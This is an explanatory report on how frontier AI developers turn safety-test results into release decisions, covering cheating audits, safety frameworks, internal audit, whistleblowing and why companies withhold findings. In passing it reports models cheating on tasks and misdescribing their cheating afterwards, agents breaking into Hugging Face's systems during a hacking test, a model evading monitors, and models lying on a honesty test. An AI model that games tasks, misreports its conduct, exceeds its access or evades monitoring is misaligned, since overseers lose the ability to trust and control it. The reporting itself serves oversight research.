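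Gray Swan tested 20 models and averaged each one's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide, but it could affect the order of models with similar scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The top of that interval is just below the 8.0 percent rate of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The testers repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats add less information than new scenarios would.

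Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal reports.

Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. According to MIRI, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. Anthropic may have reduced the behaviour, but the tasks were also different, and some tasks offer far more opportunities to cheat than others.

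Test results also depend on how cheating is defined and detected. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another language model to review each run and treats its figures as lower bounds, because the reviewer may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five frontier models in AISI's hacking tests cheated. When the testers asked the models about their conduct afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. A developer that relied on a model's own account of a test would therefore miss much of the cheating.

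## Turning audit results into a release decision

A developer that learns its agents cheat in 4 percent of test runs still has to decide whether to release them. It needs a release criterion to compare the result with, a rule for how much measurement error to allow, and someone with the authority to decide. That person can approve the release, approve it with conditions, delay it or cancel it.

### Five criteria, one set of results

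Suppose Company X tests a new version of its child-abuse screening tool on 10,000 past reports, including 1,000 in which the child was in danger. The tool misses 60 of those 1,000 children and wrongly flags 1,800 of the other 9,000 reports. On comparable sets of reports, the previous version missed 90 children and wrongly flagged 1,900 reports, while staff working without a tool missed 70 and wrongly flagged 1,000. Whether Company X should release the new version depends on which of the five main kinds of criterion it uses.

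| Criterion | Company X's rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The tool misses at most 5 percent of children in danger | It misses 6 percent | Delay |
| No worse than the previous version | It makes no more errors of either kind | It makes fewer of both | Release |
| No worse than a human or a rival product | It misses no more children than staff do | 60 against 70, a gap that could be chance | Delay for a larger test |
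| Risk reduced as far as practicable | The company adds every safeguard whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit | Staff could catch 20 more children by rereading borderline reports, at little cost | Release once staff do this |
| Benefit outweighs risk | The tool does more good than harm compared with staff alone | It finds 10 more children and wrongly flags 800 more reports | Cancel, if managers think the harm too great |

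The margin of error can also change the decision. If the tool had missed exactly 50 children, it would have met the 5 percent limit in the test, but its true error rate could easily have been higher. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is within the limit, Company X would need to see no more than about 38 misses. It should decide before the test, as with its scoring rules, whether to require that confidence or only a test result within the limit.

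Each criterion can also lead to a bad decision. The fixed threshold does not account for what happens without the product, and here a delay would leave in use an older version that misses 90 children. A dangerous product will pass a comparison with a predecessor or rival that is worse. A risk can remain intolerable after a company has reduced it as far as practicable, because nobody knows how to reduce it further. Weighing benefit against risk means that managers, who are not the people under investigation, decide whether finding one more child justifies 80 needless investigations.

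### What the three leading developers require

Frontier developers set out their release criteria in safety frameworks, an idea METR introduced in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under most frameworks, the developer first decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If it has, the developer can still release the model if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

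Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was previously committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this unusually firm promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, reasoning that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

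Anthropic now judges whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it explains its judgment in a Risk Report published every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, make this decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if the decision rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

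Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors and apply only to models that could automate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the rivals with such models have contained the risk, it will match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so.

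OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in September 2026, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees the decisions.

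The 2025 version relaxed the earlier rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in August 2026. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test that summer, and on 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the break-in and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and released it two days later.

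This was a costly slowdown but not a complete halt. OpenAI may have regarded its new security requirements as the standard the framework calls for. But in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Much of OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra compared it with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited hacking requests in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In another set of tests, Sol went after decoy targets 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low for release. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, and that its written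 reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which would have blocked the release under a rule that a new model must not be worse than its predecessor in any respect.

OpenAI released Astra with conditions. It initially reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, and it monitors the model for unauthorised actions. The limits also prevent some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted.

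There is some doubt about who now does the assessments behind such decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Google DeepMind will release a model that has reached a threshold for misuse if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) allows it to consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. But two developers could each use the other's model to justify releasing their own. The company also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

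Google DeepMind's April update to its framework tightened some rules. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a new set of lower thresholds and a higher security standard, but criticizes the governance section for lacking detail. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. In a separate report, Google (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum that approves model releases.

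### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers found many commitments too vague to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

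The researchers acknowledge that the scores partly reflect how young the field is. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of weights, and they measure what companies have written down, not what they do. They also appear to predate the 2026 revisions.

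For a broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey, with evidence up to 3 June. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision-makers. They advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives.

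Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The grades are therefore less useful than the specific findings, which readers can check against the companies' own documents. Mistral, one of four companies that did not answer the survey, objected that the index penalises models whose weights anyone can download. It argued that outsiders can scrutinise such models and that customers can build suitable safety controls into them. Anthropic defends dropping its pause promise with the argument in its policy that a single company cannot make the industry safe by stopping.

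### Disputes over whether a company kept its own rule

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking ability. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, accuses OpenAI of releasing the model without the required protections against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks broken safety promises. OpenAI replied that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring.

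The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it mentions long-range autonomy when it explains why hacking ability is dangerous. But the safeguards it lists for a High model include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere it requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or Critical. The critics' reading is therefore more natural. OpenAI's reading would also let a company avoid the requirement indefinitely by not developing a test for autonomy.

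Google's dispute concerned its 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to repeat its risk evaluations after any update that brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run more safety evaluations and concluded that it could safely release the model.

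Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which is plausible but unproven. A high score on puzzles does not show that a model is dangerous, but such a large jump almost certainly counts as a material increase in performance, so the promise to re-evaluate applied whichever model Deep Think was using. Google may have kept that promise, but outsiders have only the spokesperson's word for it.

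Two months later, Google DeepMind added a second condition in its new framework. A large gain in capability now requires a full reassessment only if the company also believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This could avoid pointless testing, but critics can no longer show a breach with a benchmark score alone.

xAI had a numerical threshold, and that did not prevent a dispute. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent. On a test of 1,000 questions, that result would have a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true rate could have been above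 the limit.

### Models that stay inside the company

Refusing to release a model does not remove the risk if the developer keeps using it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released because they have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some staff think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Staff also disagree about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

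The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean dozens or hundreds. Both companies' replies are at least consistent with a serious problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The frameworks cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, including any used for large-scale autonomous research. Google DeepMind requires an acceptable level of misalignment risk before high-risk internal use. However, it applies its deployment test for misuse only to external releases, because it considers background checks and access restrictions adequate against misuse by its own staff.

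### Who should set the threshold

Developers have a reasonable claim to set their own thresholds because they know their systems best and the science is changing too quickly for anyone to write a lasting rule. Anthropic, for example, has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February. The current threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If a legislature had written the first definition into law, it would have been much harder to revise.

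But a company that sets a threshold can also change it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that more time produces better tests. That may well be true, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is learning or making its rules easier to meet.

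A strict threshold can distort the measurement as well. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and later supported the rewrite, recalling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but his account suggests that a company's tests become less trustworthy when a bad result would stop its business, even if the threshold never moves.

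Gallagher proposes borrowing a remedy from accounting, where a private board of experts writes the standards for company accounts under the supervision of a federal regulator. Companies would contribute their knowledge without having the final say. Anthropic favours something similar in its own policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

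## Who checks the checkers inside a company

Even if outsiders set the thresholds, a developer's own staff will run most of the tests and judge most of the results. Someone has to check this work and tell the board of directors whether it is done properly. Banks and many other large companies organise such checks with the three-lines model, which separates the people who take risks, the people who challenge them and the people who report to the board.

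### The three lines at a frontier developer

In the three lines of defense model, the research and product teams are the first line. They build the models and have to find and reduce the risks. Specialists in risk, law and safety form the second line, which helps the first and challenges its work. Internal audit is the third line, and it tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) maps these roles onto AI companies but warns that safety and ethics teams rarely regard risk management as their responsibility. A company that counts these teams as its second line therefore has to tell them that managing risk is part of their job.

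Suppose a research team reports that a new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. The safety team doubts that the testers gave the model enough time and asks for another round. Internal auditors would check how the company decides which tests to run, whether anyone recorded the safety team's objection, and whether the research team answered it before the release. They would not normally repeat the test themselves. If the objection went unrecorded or unanswered, they would tell the board, even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

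The board needs internal audit's help because its outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. If a chief risk officer tells the directors that the risk from hacking is low, for example, the head of audit tells them how far to trust that report.

An auditor whose job depends on the chief executive has a reason to be lenient towards that executive. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2024 standards therefore give the board the final say on hiring and dismissing the head of audit, who can also meet directors without executives present. The standards protect pay less strongly. Executives can set it after hearing from the board, so a chief executive who can't fire an auditor may still be able to cut the auditor's bonus. Boeing's authorised employees faced similar pressure.

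AI companies often don't fully separate the job of approving releases from the job of checking them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's Chief AI Officer approves releases and also supervises the director who assesses their risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps make release decisions and so can't challenge them independently.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey, three-quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though managers may just feel safer after passing an audit. Critics worry that staff in each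 line will relax because they expect another line to catch the problem.

### Schuett's case for an audit unit

In the later paper on internal audit functions, Schuett starts from the premise that frontier risks are hard to assess. Many of the feared harms have never happened, so there are no records from which to estimate their likelihood. Tests can also mislead, because a developer may not test for a capability, the results may not carry over to real use, and the testers may themselves want to release the model. Some of a company's methods are therefore probably faulty, and nobody will notice the faults unless someone looks for them. Testers have since found cheating in hacking benchmarks, which supports this premise.

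The next premise is that boards are poorly informed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Schuett admits it is hard to tell what an audit unit would have changed. It could have given the directors evidence to show the staff, who might still have rejected the decision.

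Schuett's last premise is that developers lag behind good practice elsewhere. Judging from public information, none of the leading developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit unit. This has become less true. OpenAI, for example, now has a board committee for safety and security that can reverse release decisions.

Together these premises show that boards need better information, but outside auditors could also supply it. Schuett replies that outsiders may lack context, that companies may refuse to share secrets with them, and that their audits usually cover a single point in time. Anthropic's decision to give METR access similar to an employee's weakens that reply, although other developers may not do the same.

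Schuett also sets out the costs and limits of an audit unit:

- **Friction.** OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Auditors might have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Schuett argues that delay can serve the company too, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could see those mistakes, and they may not punish a danger that stays hidden.
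- **Capture.** Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Schuett recommends outside auditors and testers as a complement.
- **Skill.** Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. A company can teach AI to auditors or auditing to AI specialists, and Schuett suggests doing some of each.

### What to audit, and how soon the findings go stale

Schuett leaves open how a developer should set up such a unit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the main choices, starting with what to audit.

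Auditors can examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how it really behaves. They can examine the systems around it, such as the controls that protect its weights from theft and the monitoring that detects misuse. Or they can examine governance, including who may approve a release and whether warnings reach those people. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical finding about systems, in which the company deleted conversation records before investigators could work out what had caused an incident. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, and a named manager must carry this out.

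None of these audits is enough alone. Before it was hacked in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and written incident policies but had not patched a known flaw. A governance audit could have approved those documents without catching the flaw.

Gomez and colleagues argue that findings about models become outdated fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's refusals and developers keep changing the models. They cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer that audited once a year would release about three new models between audits. Monitoring and access controls change more slowly, and governance changes least.

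This ranking is a judgement, and Gomez and colleagues did not measure how quickly findings expire. Governance at AI companies can change quickly too. An audit of Anthropic's release rules completed in January 2026 would have been out of date by the end of February, when the company rewrote them. But Anthropic knew about the change and could have told its auditors, whereas a developer may not know when someone discovers a new way around a model's safeguards. The case for checking models most often therefore still holds.

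### Staff, timing and access to secrets

An in-house team can work with secret material without sending it outside the company. But it has the same credibility problem as any internal audit, and auditors recruited from a safety team might check controls they designed. Outsourcing looks more independent and is quicker to set up, but it exposes more secrets, and the provider may be reluctant to criticise a client that also buys its consulting services. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit unit in 2018, then shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

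Gomez and colleagues prefer a shared arrangement for frontier developers, in which a head of audit inside the company brings in specialists. The head can withhold the most sensitive material from the specialists, but this limits what they can establish. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about key assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

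Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing more often after serious incidents and in the riskiest areas, and running automated checks continuously. Automation saves staff from answering the same requests repeatedly, but someone then has to audit the automated checks.

For sudden problems, they propose rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks, which may still be too slow. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after concluding that it might have critical hacking ability, so a rapid review started then would have finished before the release only if OpenAI had waited for it.

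Auditors also need information, some of which would be dangerous if it leaked. Gomez and colleagues sort it into four kinds.

| Information | Examples | What it lets auditors judge | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | What the company intends to do | Low |
| Procedural | System designs, test methods | Whether the controls could work | Moderate |
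| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Whether the model and its controls behave as claimed | Highest |

A company can reduce the danger by limiting access rather than refusing it. OpenAI, for example, gave the research group Apollo Research temporary, limited access to the written reasoning of two models so that it could look for signs of scheming. Auditors who cannot see enough should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing. A board that reads only the conclusion could easily miss that the assurance was limited.

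### What standards and stock exchanges require

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI work. To conform, an organisation must audit this system at planned intervals, choose objective and impartial auditors, and report the results to the relevant managers. The standard's audit clause does not require a third line, meaning an audit unit that answers to the board. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under the standard. Certification covers the management system and does not show that a particular model is safe.

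The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to the three-lines model. Under Commitment 8, developers of the most capable models must decide who oversees the risks, who owns them, who monitors and challenges that work, and who provides assurance. The assurance role could go to a head of internal audit, who would tell the board or a similar body whether the company's risk processes are adequate. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code lets the company decide how to structure and staff this role.

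Companies choose whether to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act.

The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function, which it may outsource, though not to the firm that audits its accounts. A newly listed company has a year to comply. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected to the cost. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed on Nasdaq, so its rules do not require them to have an internal audit function.

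Schuett found signs of an internal audit function at all the big technology companies, but thought these units often neglected the risks AI poses to society. A unit that examined only the accounts and ordinary business risks could satisfy the New York rule without looking at a dangerous-capability test.

The choice of exchange could matter for developers that are new to the stock market. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale, that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had filed for one in May, and that OpenAI was expected to follow. Anthropic would have to set up an audit unit if it listed on the New York Stock Exchange, but the draft registration alone does not require one.

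### What the companies say they do

The table shows what five companies' published policies say about checking compliance. The first four entries come from the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026. The last comes from Microsoft's February 2025 framework.

| Company | Who checks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | An outside reviewer, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its main procedures |
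| OpenAI | Outside auditors check security controls for models with High capability |
| Google DeepMind | An internal safety council periodically reviews how the framework is carried out; the framework mentions no audit function |
| Meta | An internal governance function reviews risk management and oversees compliance; the framework mentions no audit function |
| Microsoft | The company's internal audit unit and board oversight also cover the framework |

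Microsoft's arrangement is the closest to a third line on paper, but a sentence in a framework does not show how often the auditors examine AI systems or what they find. Anthropic's review is more specific and uses an outside reviewer, but it covers only procedure. The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report on time without judging whether the report was right.

Any of these companies could have an audit unit that examines AI safety and not mention the unit in its framework. Google, for instance, may have assigned the role that Commitment 8 requires and described it only in reports to the EU. But outsiders cannot rely on a check that a company has not disclosed.

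### When internal critics leave

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team and co-wrote the 2020 paper that proposed SMACTR. In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for complying and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. Google ended her employment immediately. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that the team had submitted it too late for proper review.

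Mitchell then searched her work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had apologised in December for the distrust that Gebru's departure caused. After an internal inquiry, Google promised to change how it handled research reviews and some departures.

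The two sides still disagree about who was at fault. But the team was part of Google's research division, so its leaders reported to the executive in charge of the kind of research they criticised. A head of internal audit would have reported to the board and could not have been dismissed without its approval. The head's staff would not have had that protection and would have depended on their boss to defend them.

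OpenAI has lost several internal critics. Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had more to do. Later that year, after more safety researchers had left, OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial.

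In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements why she lost her job. An independent board committee could at least have examined the evidence before the dismissal.

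David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, had resigned by early October 2026. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He also thought that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

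Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI prepares its releases, but his essay is one person's judgement. OpenAI does sometimes slow down, as it did that August when it put its largest training run on hold. Around the same time, it reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between those dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

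His complaint would be difficult to audit because he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and a company can rush while following every rule. One possible criterion is Commitment 8, under which signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture where staff can challenge decisions. Auditors could interview the people who wrote the safety reports and check how often launches went ahead with their questions unanswered.

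### What whistleblower channels add

Employees may come across problems that the auditors' plan does not cover. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking behavior in a model, but whose manager wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who are independent of that manager and could take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer would not have to reveal its secrets to an outsider.

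A reporting channel is less useful if reports go to the people whose conduct is in question. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy and offers more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. At Meta, reports go to the governance function, the risk director and the Chief AI Officer, so a complaint about a rushed release would reach the person who approved it. The Future of Life Institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee, though Meta's framework promises to protect people who report in good faith.

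OpenAI tracks and investigates reports under its Raising Concerns Policy. Google DeepMind's framework does not mention a reporting channel, but the company gave the institute a copy of its internal whistleblowing policy.

California now requires large frontier developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and to update them every month on the investigation. The law covers concerns about specific and substantial dangers to the public and breaches of the state's frontier AI law. An employee who thinks, as Robinson did, that launches come too fast might have nothing to report in either category.

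## Why companies keep their own findings private

Companies rarely publish what their auditors, safety staff and whistleblowers tell them. The AI market mostly doesn't meet the assumptions behind a well-known argument in economics that competition should push nearly all companies to publish such findings, because buyers would assume the worst about any company that stayed silent.

### Why silence should fail

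Suppose a hundred AI companies have each audited their product, and the quality scores run evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers know the distribution but not each company's score, so they pay a price equal to the score they expect. If every company stays silent, that price is 50. A company with a score of 90 can then gain 40 by publishing its audit, and every other company above 50 also gains by publishing.

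Once the companies scoring above 50 have published, buyers can work out that the silent ones score between 0 and 50, and pay them only 25. Companies scoring between 25 and 50 now do better by publishing. That lowers the price of a silent company's product to 12.5, and the process continues until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman described it in 1981, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. If AI companies behaved this way, they would publish their findings without a law requiring it.

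*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind the result: quality is a single thing that every buyer values, each company knows its own quality, publishing is free, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a company publishes nothing. Outsiders must also be able to verify what a company publishes. AI products fail the first condition badly. A developer can publish a model's excellent programming scores without disclosing how often it flatters users, and buyers who never thought about flattery will not think less of the model for the omission.

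### When silence pays

Now suppose that publishing costs a company 20 points of value, perhaps because rivals learn from the audit or lawyers quote it in court. Call the lowest score worth publishing T. Silent companies have scores from 0 to T, so buyers pay them T/2. A company at exactly T earns the same either way:

T − 20 = T/2, so T = 40

Companies that score below 40 don't publish their findings, and buyers pay each of them 20. If a company with a score of 35 published, buyers would pay it 35, but it would keep only 15 after the 20 it costs to publish.

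Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia developed this explanation in the early 1980s. Smith derives two further consequences in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If the cost of publishing reaches the gap between the best score and the average, which is 50 here, nobody publishes. Publishing also doesn't raise the average price, because buyers pay 50 on average whether or not companies publish. In the example, 60 percent of companies each spend 20 points to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, an average loss of 12 points per company. Companies as a group would therefore be better off if they could all commit to not publishing.

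A company can also benefit from withholding its findings when publishing is free, provided that outsiders don't know whether it has any. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price but not change future earnings. He argued that because some managers have no information, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or nothing to report.

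Suppose there are 200 companies and only 100 have tested their products. The untested ones are worth 50 on average. Tested companies with scores below T also stay silent. There are about T of them, worth T/2 on average, so buyers pay every silent company the average of the two groups. A tested company at the cutoff is again indifferent:

T = (100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T)

This gives a cutoff of about 41.4. If nine in ten companies had tested, silence would look more suspicious, and the cutoff would fall to about 24.

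Smith suggests using the cost explanation where outsiders know the information exists, and Dye's explanation where they don't. Both apply to AI developers. OpenAI is known to test its models' hacking ability, so if it withheld those results, the likely reason would be the cost of publishing them. But outsiders may not know whether a company has studied how a chatbot affects lonely users over a year. The Alignment Research Center has suggested that labs publish a list of the dangerous capabilities they test for, which would let readers see which results were missing.

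Neither model explains why a company would publish bad news, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade monitors. In both, managers care only about today's price. Smith points out that managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they reveal a problem late.

Even a company with good results can have other reasons to keep them private. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, none of which wanted to publish evidence of long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful, because the evidence would have reduced demand for all brands. A company may also worry that if it publishes a good result this year, people will expect it to publish the next one, which could be worse.

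### Whether buyers notice silence

Unraveling depends on sceptical buyers, and experiments suggest that people are not sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a game in which a sender could reveal private information or say nothing. Senders revealed the information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, but many receivers who were told nothing still guessed too generously. The senders expected this, and those who thought receivers would be generous withheld more.

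The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers of AI products seldom get such feedback. Someone who buys a laptop with an undisclosed battery problem will find out within months, but a company that licenses a hiring tool may never learn that the tool rejects good candidates over 50. To take a more ordinary example, according to Dranove and Jin, restaurant owners have usually not displayed their hygiene reports until regulators made them, and diners evidently kept eating at their restaurants.

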